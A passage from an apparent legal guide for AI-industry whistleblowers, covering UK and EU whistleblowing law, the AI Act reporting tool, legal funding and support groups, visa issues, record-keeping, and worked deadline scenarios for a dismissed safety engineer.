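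A report can also be used against the person who made it. If the case goes to trial, the defence will normally get a copy, and in a later civil suit the company may be able to demand one. If an engineer tells an officer that she was fired "for missing deadlines, supposedly", the company's lawyer may later quote her. Knowingly making a false report of a crime is a crime. Since 2021, California has also allowed defamation suits over police reports that the person knew were false or made with reckless disregard for the truth.

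Reporting a crime can also expose someone who holds company files to prosecution. If an engineer reports that someone broke into her laptop, detectives may want to examine it. Stealing trade secrets is a crime under state and federal law, so any source code she copied before leaving the company could be evidence against her. The federal immunity for confidential reports to officials wouldn't cover code unrelated to her report. Unless she is in immediate danger, she should talk to a lawyer before going to the police. She shouldn't delete the files first, because destroying evidence can be a separate offence.

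## Routes in the United Kingdom and European Union

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both expanded into London, Dublin, Paris and Munich. Staff in those cities usually can't rely on California's whistleblower laws. But European countries, unlike the United States, don't have employment at will, so an employer normally needs an acceptable reason to dismiss an established employee, even one who never reported anything.

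### Which country's law applies

The place where a person normally works usually matters more than the company's nationality. British tribunals ask whether the job has a strong enough connection with Great Britain. A researcher who works in London easily meets that test, even if her contract is with a Californian company and names California law. In the EU, the Rome I regulation lets an employer and employee choose which law governs their contract, but their choice can't remove protections the employee would have in the country where they habitually work. An engineer based in Munich who spends a month in San Francisco therefore keeps her German rights. Cases are harder when people divide their time between countries.

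Staff in Europe often receive shares from the American parent company under a separate agreement governed by American law. A London tribunal can compensate a worker for shares lost through a dismissal, but a dispute over the terms of the grant may still go to an American court or arbitrator.

### The subjects British law protects

Parliament passed Britain's whistleblowing law in 1998. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) traces it to scandals and disasters in which staff had often known of serious problems but feared the consequences of speaking out. The rules are now in Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Northern Ireland has separate legislation.

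A worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of these:

- a criminal offence;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to any individual's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of any of the above.

Parliament added sexual harassment from 6 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*.

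The item on health and safety is the most useful for AI workers. It has no minimum number of victims, and the danger doesn't have to break any rule. The employee who feared 30 deaths could rely on it, even though SB 53 might leave them unprotected. The problem can also be anywhere in the world, so a London researcher can report a model that colleagues are training in California.

The harm can lie in the future, but it must be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), which concerned a predicted breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal took this to mean more probable than not. If tribunals apply the same meaning to danger, a company could argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe isn't enough. The worker could reasonably answer that endangering people means exposing them to a risk, and that a 10% chance of death is a serious risk. A worker would be wise to write that a release puts people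 in danger, and to give the estimate, rather than predict that people will die.

The disclosure must also contain information, which the Court of Appeal in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) took to require enough specific facts to be capable of showing the problem. Jacob Coxon's remark about "gambling with our lives" would probably not meet that standard on its own, while a test log in which a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent probably would.

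A worker who commits an offence by making a disclosure loses protection. This matters most to people who do national security work, because the Official Secrets Acts make some disclosures criminal.

### Employers, officials and the press

Reporting to the employer is the easiest route, since the worker does not have to meet any further conditions. The same is true of telling a lawyer about the problem to get advice. If the problem is mainly somebody else's responsibility, the worker can report it to them instead.

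A worker reporting to an official body must normally choose a "prescribed person", a body on a government list. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter is within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true.

No body on the list has a general remit for AI safety. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, is a research organisation and can't order a company to withdraw one. A worker therefore has to fit the warning into an older remit. The Information Commissioner deals with misuse of personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority with misled investors. The Health and Safety Executive probably comes closest, because its entry includes danger to the public from work activities, but it has little to do with software. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for subjects that another listed body covers. Ministers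 sometimes amend the list, so a worker should check it before sending anything.

The test for going to the press, or posting on X, is stricter. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. One of these must also apply:

- The worker reasonably expects retaliation for telling the employer or a prescribed person.
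- No prescribed person covers the matter, and the worker reasonably expects that evidence will disappear if the employer finds out.
- The worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person much the same thing.

The lack of an AI safety regulator makes the second condition easier to meet. To judge whether the worker acted reasonably, a tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem is and whether it is continuing. If the worker had already reported the problem to the employer or an official body, the tribunal also considers the response.

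If the failure is "exceptionally serious", the worker doesn't have to meet any of the three conditions but must still meet the other requirements. A model that could help kill thousands of people is an obvious candidate. Even then, a tribunal would view a careful conversation with a specialist reporter more favourably than a post containing the full test results. These rules still offer considerably more protection than Section 1102.5.

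### A claim in the employment tribunal

An employee dismissed for making a protected disclosure can claim unfair dismissal from the first day of the job. A wider group of workers can claim for other harm, which is called a "detriment". Under section 47B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker can also bring a claim against a colleague who retaliated. The employer is liable for the colleague's retaliation, even if it didn't know, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

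Detriment and dismissal claims have different tests of causation. In a detriment claim, the employer must show why it acted, and the worker wins if the disclosure materially influenced that action. In an employee's dismissal claim, the disclosure must be the only or main reason for the dismissal, which is harder to prove than California's contributing-factor test. The Californian safety engineer who admitted copying files would lose a dismissal claim in London if the copying was the main reason she was dismissed.

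British law helps whistleblowers when a manager hides the motive for their dismissal. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a manager invented a case of poor performance against a whistleblower, and the person who dismissed her believed it. The UK Supreme Court treated the whistleblowing as the real reason for her dismissal.

An employee who can't prove a protected disclosure may still have an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. According to the UK government's *Factsheet* on the Employment Rights Act 2025, the minimum length of service for that claim falls from two years to six months, and the cap on compensation is removed. The government planned both changes for January 2027.

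The deadline for most tribunal claims has increased from three months to six for acts on or after 1 October 2026, according to *Employment Tribunal Time Limits to Increase*, a guide by the trade union law firm Thompsons. For a dismissal, the limit depends on the dismissal date. Someone dismissed on 30 September 2026 has until 29 December to claim, while someone dismissed a day later has until 31 March 2027. Stevens & Bolton's *Employment tribunal time limits to double from October 2026* (2026) explains that for a series of related acts, the limit depends on the date of the last one. The worker must normally contact the conciliation service Acas before claiming. Conciliation can last up to 12 weeks and usually extends the time to claim.

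Interim relief has a much shorter deadline. An employee must apply within seven days of the dismissal, so someone dismissed on a Monday has until the following Monday, but they don't need to go to Acas first. The employee has to show a "pretty good chance" of winning, which tribunals treat as more than slightly better than even. If the employer refuses to take the employee back, the tribunal can order it to keep paying them until the case ends. An employee who later loses doesn't have to repay the money. For a researcher on £150,000 whose case takes 18 months, the order would be worth £225,000 before tax. Few people manage to prepare a strong application in a week, particularly if the company has cut off their email.

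Compensation for whistleblowing has no upper limit and can include lost salary and benefits. A tribunal can award money for injured feelings in a detriment claim, but not for the dismissal itself. It can reduce an award by up to 25% if the worker made the disclosure in bad faith, for example because of a grudge, according to MyLawyer's *What qualifies as disclosure?*. Tribunals can also order reinstatement but rarely do, and an employer that refuses usually just pays more compensation.

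### The dispute over Google DeepMind's contracts

Any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer, including a settlement agreement, is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. This rule doesn't free the worker to criticise the company generally.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in Britain, resigned in October 2026 over Google's growing military work. She told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, but that she had decided to speak anyway. Colleagues then found similar clauses in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion about them. *Google DeepMind* (2026), Radar Digital's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that a Google executive told staff the company does not apply the restriction to former employees.

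Google has dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Staff want the company to amend those contracts too. Their request is reasonable, because a signed amendment would bind the company even if managers changed their minds about enforcement.

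The clause couldn't stop a researcher from telling Google that a model endangers people. But an objection to a lawful military contract may not concern any subject on the statutory list, so someone like Liguori may have little protection if Google enforces the clause.

### British limits on secrecy agreements

On 24 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced stricter limits on NDAs from January. According to *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), victims of crime will be able to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed an NDA. New agreements between workers and employers will also be unable to silence people who experience or witness harassment at work. The government promised to set out plans for freelancers in 2027. Layla Moran, a Member of Parliament who had raised the issue with Burnham the week before,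 welcomes the speed of the announcement in *NDAs must never be used to silence victims* (2026) but argues that the law should protect everyone.

The harassment rule won't help people who have already signed agreements. In November, Sarah Wynn-Williams, whom an arbitrator has barred from criticising Meta, urged Burnham to extend the rule to past agreements. The case for doing so is strong if the purpose is to expose harassment, because many of the people who know about it signed years ago. Companies can reply that they paid for those promises under the law at the time. Parliament could meet part of that objection by freeing people to speak about harassment while leaving the other terms in force.

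AI safety warnings seldom involve harassment or a crime against the person speaking, so neither the January changes nor a retrospective version would add much protection for the people who give them. Their protection still depends on the older rule about protected disclosures.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

An EU directive specifies what member states' laws must achieve and leaves the details to each state. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 therefore sets a minimum, and a worker in Dublin or Munich relies on Irish or German law.

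The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, data protection and financial services. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the directive's scope, whatever their motive for reporting it.

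It protects an unusually wide range of people, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, managers, volunteers, former staff, job applicants, and people who work for suppliers and subcontractors. It also protects those who help someone report in confidence, and colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation through their work, so a couple employed by different AI companies would have better protection in Paris than in San Francisco.

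A worker has three ways to report:

1. **Inside the organisation.** Companies with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.
2. **To a public authority.** The worker can do this without reporting internally first. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
3. **To the public.** The worker can do this if an authority received a report and nobody took appropriate action in time. The worker can also go public straight away if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

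If the worker sues, they must show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the company proves that it acted for other, justified reasons. Unlike California's similar presumption, this one has no 90-day limit.

A person who meets the directive's conditions isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This protection can cover trade secrets, even in a permitted disclosure to the public. The American trade-secret immunity doesn't cover public disclosures.

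### The AI Act and the AI Office's reporting tool

The Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, since 2 August 2026. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives that date as the start of protection against retaliation.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened its reporting tool in November 2025. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* points out that people who used it early were exposed to retaliation. This applied only to people whose reports concerned nothing but the AI Act. Someone whose report also revealed a breach of another law, such as data protection law, could already have had protection.

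The European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool is open to people professionally connected to a company that provides a general-purpose AI model, or to certain other AI systems. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says they can also attach documents. Outside critics can use a separate complaint tool, which CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes as open to any person or organisation.

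The AI Office can investigate providers of general-purpose models and, since August 2026, fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A worker who suffers retaliation has to go to the courts or labour authorities of the country where they work.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The amendments would not change the article that extends whistleblower protection to the Act. But a delay can narrow what workers may report, because a company can't breach a duty that hasn't taken effect. Someone who wants to report a high-risk system should check that the duty was in force at the time.

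A DeepMind researcher in London could report a breach of the AI Act to the AI Office, but British law would decide whether the report was protected. British law can protect reports about breaches of foreign legal obligations. However, the AI Office isn't a British prescribed person, so the researcher would probably have to meet the same strict test as someone who went to a newspaper. Telling the employer first would help the researcher meet that test.

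### The EU directive against abusive lawsuits

Critics in the EU may also get help from a 2024 directive on abusive lawsuits against people who take part in public debate. It lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded claims early, make the company put up money for the critic's legal costs, and penalise a company that sues to silence someone. The directive doesn't apply to criminal cases or arbitration, so it wouldn't help in a case like Meta's arbitration against Wynn-Williams.

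The directive also applies only to cases with cross-border implications. If a French company sues a critic in Paris over events in France, the case may be purely domestic, but the directive should apply if an American AI company sues the same critic there. When a company based outside the EU brings an abusive suit in an American court against someone who lives in the EU, that person can seek compensation in the courts of their home country. Courts in the EU must also refuse to enforce the American judgment if the claim was clearly unfounded or abusive under their own law.

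Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put the directive into national law. Malta did so in 2024, but most states had not passed the necessary legislation by the end of 2025. A critic should find out whether their country has acted, because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

The directive doesn't cover Britain. Parliament has legislated against abusive suits in England and Wales only where they concern speech about economic crime. An English defamation defendant who relies on truth has to prove it, whereas in the United States the plaintiff usually has to prove the statement false. A company suing in England must at least show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss.

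### One contractor in four cities

Suppose a contractor tests a new model and finds that, with a little extra prompting, it helps plan how to poison a city's water supply. The developer has run every test the law requires and published honest results, and no rule forbids the release. She emails the company's head of safety about her finding, and a week later the company ends her contract. SB 53 would not protect her in California because she isn't an employee.

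UK whistleblowing law covers the subject of the London tester's report, because she reasonably believes that the model endangers people's health or safety, but her status could prevent her from claiming. She is a worker if she has agreed to do the testing personally and the developer isn't simply a client of her business. She is also protected if an agency supplied her and she had little say over her terms. Someone who runs a testing business with several clients and can send a substitute probably isn't protected. If the tester qualifies, she has six months to claim for a detriment, and the company must show why it dropped her. She can't get interim relief, which is only for employees.

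In the EU, the directive covers her as a contractor, but the subject of her report may cause difficulty because the directive only protects reports of breaches. She should check the AI Act before accepting that the company has broken no rule. The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including serious risks to public health and safety. A company doesn't meet this duty by running the right tests if it then ignores an alarming result.

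If there really is no breach, her protection depends on whether national law goes further than the directive:

| Where she works | Is she covered as a contractor? | Is a danger that breaks no rule covered? |
|---|---|---|
| London | Usually, unless she runs her own business | Yes, if it endangers anyone's health or safety |
| Dublin | Yes | Yes, in much the same terms as in Britain |
| Paris | Yes | Probably, as a threat to the public interest |
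| Munich | Yes | Probably not, unless the company defeated the purpose of a rule |

The contractor in Munich therefore has the most to gain from wording her report carefully. If she writes only that the model is dangerous, the company can say she reported no breach. If she has reasonable grounds to believe that the company failed to reduce a systemic risk, she should say so, describe the test result, and name the duty in the AI Act.

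## Finding a lawyer, paying for one and meeting the deadlines

The contractor in Munich can fit her report to the AI Act only if she learns what the Act requires before she sends it. An engineer in San Francisco likewise needs to learn the relevant law before she reports. A lawyer who reads her draft can suggest naming the law the company may have broken, or sending the report to an agency as well as to her manager. If she first contacts a lawyer after she is dismissed, the lawyer has to rely on the report as she wrote it.

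### Advice before a disclosure

Confidential conversations with a lawyer about legal advice are privileged, so the company normally can't obtain them, even in a lawsuit. An employee can therefore be frank about her doubts, including doubts about her own conduct. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so she can't hide a document by giving it to her lawyer. She can lose the protection by forwarding the lawyer's advice to a friend.

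Attorney-client privilege can apply before a person hires a lawyer. The Government Accountability Project tells people who apply for its help that their applications are privileged, and it has defeated two subpoenas that would have made it reveal names. Few employment lawyers could judge an alarming test result without a technical expert. A lawyer can consult one under the same protection, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide to legal funding.

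Early advice also helps with the order of filings, which matters most for Dodd-Frank and the federal contractor statutes.

The company's lawyers can't give her this advice, because they represent the company. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell their company's lawyers. But that privilege belongs to the company, which can pass her words to prosecutors or refuse to show her the findings of an investigation she prompted. AIWI criticises OpenAI's policy on raising concerns for not ruling out this use of privilege and for not clearly separating the handling of reports from the legal department and executives.

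An in-house lawyer who sympathises with an employee may still be unable to help her. The British whistleblowing charity Protect has written guidance for in-house lawyers on the conflict between their duty to the client and the public interest, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026). Telling the general counsel can still be a protected disclosure.

Companies prepare early too. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing for employers by the law firm Debevoise, warns that the spread of AI and public scepticism about it make staff complaints more likely.

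### Choosing and paying a lawyer

Most dismissed workers need an employment lawyer who represents employees. The National Employment Lawyers Association has a public directory. Some large firms will have to refuse because they already represent AI companies, so a caller should name the company first and describe the case only after the firm has checked for conflicts. It's worth asking whether the lawyer has used the federal contractor statutes, because many employment lawyers rarely need them.

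Under a contingency agreement, the lawyer takes a share of what the client recovers and charges no fee if the client loses. Shares of a third to 40% are common. If a case settles for $300,000 and the share is 40%, the lawyer gets $120,000 and the client keeps $180,000, minus costs such as expert witness fees. Under some agreements, the client owes those costs even after losing. Contingency works well for someone with large lost earnings, but badly for someone who found a new job within a month or mainly wants the old one back, because there may be little money for the lawyer to share.

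Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower receives 15–30% of what the government recovers, and the lawyer normally takes a percentage of that share. If the government recovers $10 million and the whistleblower gets 20%, a lawyer charging 40% of that share would receive $800,000 and the whistleblower would keep $1.2 million. AIWI puts the lawyer's fee in some reward cases at 15–30% of the government's recovery, which looks like a mistake.

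A lawyer may be more willing to take a case with modest damages if the court can award legal fees. But the court decides on fees only at the end of the case, and it may award less than the lawyer billed. In a settlement, the worker has to negotiate the fees along with the other terms.

Bills for workers who pay by the hour vary widely. AIWI says legal fees in retaliation cases commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, but Trevor Murray's came to $1.77 million after a trial and years of appeals. Many people who couldn't afford a full case can still pay for a few hours of advice before they report anything.

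### Organisations that help whistleblowers

Well-known whistleblowers can attract lawyers who work for free. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Daniel Kokotajlo after Vox published his story, and represented the "Right to Warn" group without charge. Lesser-known whistleblowers usually have to apply to a nonprofit, and most of these nonprofits are small.

The Signals Network's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) counts 556 requests for help in 2025, more than three times the previous year's total. The group supported 79 people, about one for every seven requests, though some of the other requests may have been outside its remit. It budgeted $105,000 for its protection programme in the year to June 2026, excluding staff and consultants. That is roughly $1,300 for each person it supported in 2025, which might pay for some legal advice or a temporary move but wouldn't cover a lawsuit.

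Psst, a nonprofit for tech workers, had five employees and a network of outside lawyers in August 2025 (Rachyl Jones, *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, 2025). People can deposit information in its encrypted "safe" and either talk to a lawyer at once or, according to *Time*, ask Psst to act only if someone else raises a similar concern. Reporting as a group makes it harder for a company to single anyone out. But a similar report may never come, and legal deadlines keep running while the person waits.

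Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, set up a fund for AI safety whistleblowers. According to AIWI's *LASST*, the fund accepts contractors as well as employees, doesn't ask whistleblowers to prove financial need, and can pay for answering subpoenas. The fund may have closed. AIWI lists it as available, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, marks it "Inactive". Anyone counting on a grant should first ask LASST whether the fund is still open.

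People who warn of a danger that breaks no law may also find it harder to get help. According to AIWI's guides, Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and the Government Accountability Project only take cases that involve suspected lawbreaking or a legal issue. AIWI lists no such condition for LASST or Psst. It also reports that lawyers at the first two groups are licensed in several eastern states and Washington, DC, but not in California, so a Californian with a claim under state law will probably need a local lawyer as well.

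AIWI can help someone who isn't yet sure there is a problem. Its *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* describes a service called Third Opinion, which puts an employee's anonymous question to independent experts. Employees should leave confidential information out of the question, as AIWI asks, especially because AIWI refers people to other organisations for privileged advice.

In Britain, Protect runs a free advice line for workers at any level in any sector. It took on 3,589 new cases in 2025, and 71% of the whistleblowers who called said they had suffered reprisals such as bullying or dismissal. These callers aren't typical of everyone who raises a concern, because people whose employers respond well have little reason to call.

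Some applicants will want to know who funds these groups:

- The Signals Network names the MacArthur and Knight foundations, *The New York Times* and the Future of Life Institute, among others. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute in 2025, so a company might use that grant to question a whistleblower's motives.
- Psst raised its first money from a Silicon Valley community fund and from individuals it declined to name, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.
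- Whistleblower Aid relies on donations and asks people who may need its lawyers not to donate.
- Protect gets grants from charitable trusts but earns most of its income by training and advising employers. A caller can ask whether their own employer is a client.

| Organisation | Whom it accepts | Main help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI | Staff of leading AI companies | Expert opinions; introductions to lawyers and funds | Refers people elsewhere for representation |
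| LASST | AI insiders, including contractors, and their supporters | Legal advice; grants for legal costs in the US | No living or security costs; may have closed |
| Psst | Current and former tech workers worldwide | Free legal advice; grants; matching with others | Few staff |
| The Signals Network | People in tech and other sectors worldwide | Lawyer referrals; grants for legal, living and security costs | Can support few of those who ask |
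| Whistleblower Aid | Insiders in tech, government and national security | Representation, free except for a small share of any SEC reward | Needs suspected lawbreaking |
| Government Accountability Project | Whistleblowers on issues of broad public interest | Representation at reduced rates, or free for unemployed people without resources | No anonymous applications |
| Protect | Workers in the UK | Free legal advice | Mostly advice rather than representation |

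Applying to one of these groups doesn't extend any deadline. The Government Accountability Project warns that some deadlines are as short as 30 days and that applicants must keep track of their own.

### Workers on visas

A dismissed worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled professionals, may have to leave the country long before any retaliation claim is decided. Under the current rule, the worker can usually stay for up to 60 days after the job ends, or until their authorised stay runs out if that is sooner (Shen, 2026, *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, a submission by the US Chamber of Commerce). This grace period doesn't itself allow them to work, but an H-1B worker can often start a new job as soon as the new employer files a petition. The same period applies to several other work visas, including the O-1 for people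 of extraordinary ability.

The 60 days start the day after the job ends, and the end date usually depends on the last day for which the company pays wages, according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Guidance for Nonimmigrant Workers Following an Employment Termination*. A visa holder may therefore gain more from an extra month on the payroll than from the same money as a lump sum. An immigration lawyer should check any such deal, because officials may question it if the worker has nothing to do.

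In September 2026, the government proposed abolishing the grace period, which would require affected workers to leave the country as soon as their employment ends, according to Reuters' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026). NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026) reports that public comments closed on 10 November and that the proposal gave no effective date. A visa holder should check the current rule before making a report that could get them fired.

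Workers on employer-sponsored visas may need to see an immigration lawyer before an employment lawyer. The lawyer who filed the visa petition usually represents the company, or both the company and the worker, so the worker needs a separate lawyer. Someone who leaves the country can still pursue a claim from abroad, but reinstatement is worth much less without permission to return.

H-1B workers have their own, narrow protection against retaliation. The federal rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *What protection do employees have from retaliation* (2025), protects workers who disclose breaches of the H-1B programme's requirements. It would cover a report that the company pays less than the wage it promised the government, but not a warning about a dangerous model. The Department of Labor can order reinstatement and back wages, fine the employer up to $5,000 for each violation and bar it from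 the programme for two years. According to *Filing a Wage Complaint for H-1B LCA Violations*, immigration officials may also treat an employer's retaliation as "extraordinary circumstances", which could help a worker who applies late to extend or change their status.

The deadline for an H-1B complaint is 12 months, as a federal court in New York explained in *Aleutian Capital Partners LLC v. Perez et al* (2017). In *Jain v Metro Mile Inc* (2022), a Labor Department judge awarded an H-1B worker almost four months of back wages but dismissed his retaliation claim because he had brought it too late. The events happened in February 2019, and the decision came in July 2022, long after any grace period would have run out.

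Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which are for people who help with criminal investigations. At present, a law enforcement agency has to request the visa, and giving a safety warning wouldn't by itself qualify someone for one.

### Keeping lawful records

An employee who expects a dispute should start a dated chronology of what happened, who was present and who said what. The company may be able to demand the chronology in a lawsuit, so it should contain facts and leave out insults and guesses. It is more likely to be privileged if a lawyer asks for it.

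The employee can normally keep their own contract, share agreement, performance reviews and pay statements. They don't have to search company systems for these. California employers must give current and former employees their personnel file within 30 days of a written request and their pay records within 21 days. The right to the personnel file does not apply while a related lawsuit is pending, so the request should come before the lawsuit.

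It is risky to keep this chronology on a work laptop or to use one to contact a lawyer. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court held that a worker's emails to her lawyer weren't privileged, because she had sent them from a work computer that company policy allowed her employer to inspect. A personal phone can have the same problem if it runs the company's management software. In its guides, AIWI advises people to avoid work email, devices and networks when they contact a support group, and *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)* asks for a short timeline and no attachments in the first message.

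Once a dispute is likely, the employee should not delete anything relevant, even if it is embarrassing. They should also turn off disappearing messages and return the company's laptop without wiping it. A judge who learns that an employee destroyed messages can tell the jury to assume the messages would have hurt the employee's case.

### A dismissal, a demand letter and a threat

Suppose a safety engineer works in San Francisco for a large, privately held AI developer that supplies a model to a civilian federal agency. She is a covered employee under SB 53. On 15 February 2027 she emails the company's head of safety and the federal official who oversees the contract. She warns that the model could help someone spread a disease that would kill hundreds of people, and that the company skipped a test its published safety framework requires.

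The company dismisses her on 1 March. On 10 March its lawyers write to demand that she retract her claims and return "stolen" documents by 17 March. On 12 March someone using an anonymous account sends her a photograph of her front door and threatens to shoot her that weekend.

| Route | Last filing date | What it could achieve | What it would leave unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police report and restraining order | No fixed date, but she should call the police at once | An investigation; an order to stay away, if anyone identifies the sender | Her job, pay and equity |
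| Reply to the demand letter | 17 March 2027, a date the company chose | Possibly no lawsuit | Her job and pay; the company can still sue |
| OSHA workplace-safety complaint | 31 March 2027 | Reinstatement and back pay, if she also reported a danger to staff | A warning only about the public |
| National Labor Relations Board charge | 1 September 2027 | Reinstatement and back pay, if she acted with or for colleagues over working conditions | A warning only about the public; damages for distress |
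| Labor Commissioner complaint | 1 March 2028 | Reinstatement and lost wages, without a lawyer | Damages for distress |
| Lawsuit for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy | 1 March 2029 | Lost pay, damages for distress and punitive damages | A danger that breaches no established public policy |
| Lawsuit under Section 1102.5 and SB 53 | 1 March 2030, but perhaps 1 March 2028 for the civil penalty | An early order to reinstate her; damages; legal fees | A public hearing, if her contract requires arbitration |
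| Inspector General complaint | 1 March 2030 | Reinstatement, back pay and legal costs; later, a jury trial | Intelligence work; any claim the company has against her |

The table is based on the assumption that SB 53 claims have the same three-year limit as Section 1102.5 claims. It leaves out Sarbanes-Oxley, because the company is privately held, and Dodd-Frank, because she didn't write to the SEC before her dismissal.

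She should deal with the threat first and tell the police about her dispute with the company, but she has no evidence yet that anyone there sent the message. Her lawyer should answer the demand letter, because a hasty retraction could damage her claim and she may need the documents as evidence.

Going to the Inspector General before the Labor Commissioner looks like the better choice, because the contractor statute covers a danger even if no law was broken and keeps the claim out of arbitration. If she files with the Inspector General on 1 April 2027, the 210-day wait ends on 28 October, four months before the Labor Commissioner's deadline. If she agrees to a 180-day extension, the wait runs past that deadline to late April 2028, so she would have to decide whether to file with the Labor Commissioner before it ended.

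Her stock options and visa may set other deadlines. Stock options often lapse 90 days after a job ends, which would be 30 May 2027. She may need a lot of cash to buy the shares before then, and filing a retaliation complaint doesn't extend the period. If she has an H-1B visa and the company paid her until 1 March, her grace period ends on 30 April under the current rule.

### The same events for a contractor or an outside critic

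If she were a self-employed tester, she would lose most of the routes in the table. The San Francisco Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so this is common. She could argue that California law treats her as an employee, but she would have to meet the same deadlines. If she instead worked for a testing firm subcontracted on the federal contract, and that firm dismissed her, she could still complain to the Inspector General.

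A self-employed tester can also sue for breach of her contract. California generally allows four years to sue over a written contract, so she would have until 1 March 2031. She may recover only unpaid fees if the contract let the company end it at any time. The demand letter and the threat need the same response as before.

An outside critic who received the same letter and threat would have only the first two routes in the table, because she had no job to lose. She would face other deadlines if the company sued her. If it served her with a California lawsuit on 5 April 2027, she would normally have to respond by 5 May and file any anti-SLAPP motion by 4 June.

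She would also have to look elsewhere for help, because most of the whistleblower groups exist for insiders, though LASST's fund was open to supporters such as journalists and The Signals Network sets no employment requirement. Free-speech groups are a better prospect. ACLU NorCal and Public Citizen, for example, defended Fredric Eshelman's anonymous critic. Some home insurance policies also pay to defend against a defamation claim, usually only if the policyholder tells the insurer promptly, so she should read hers as soon as the letter arrives.
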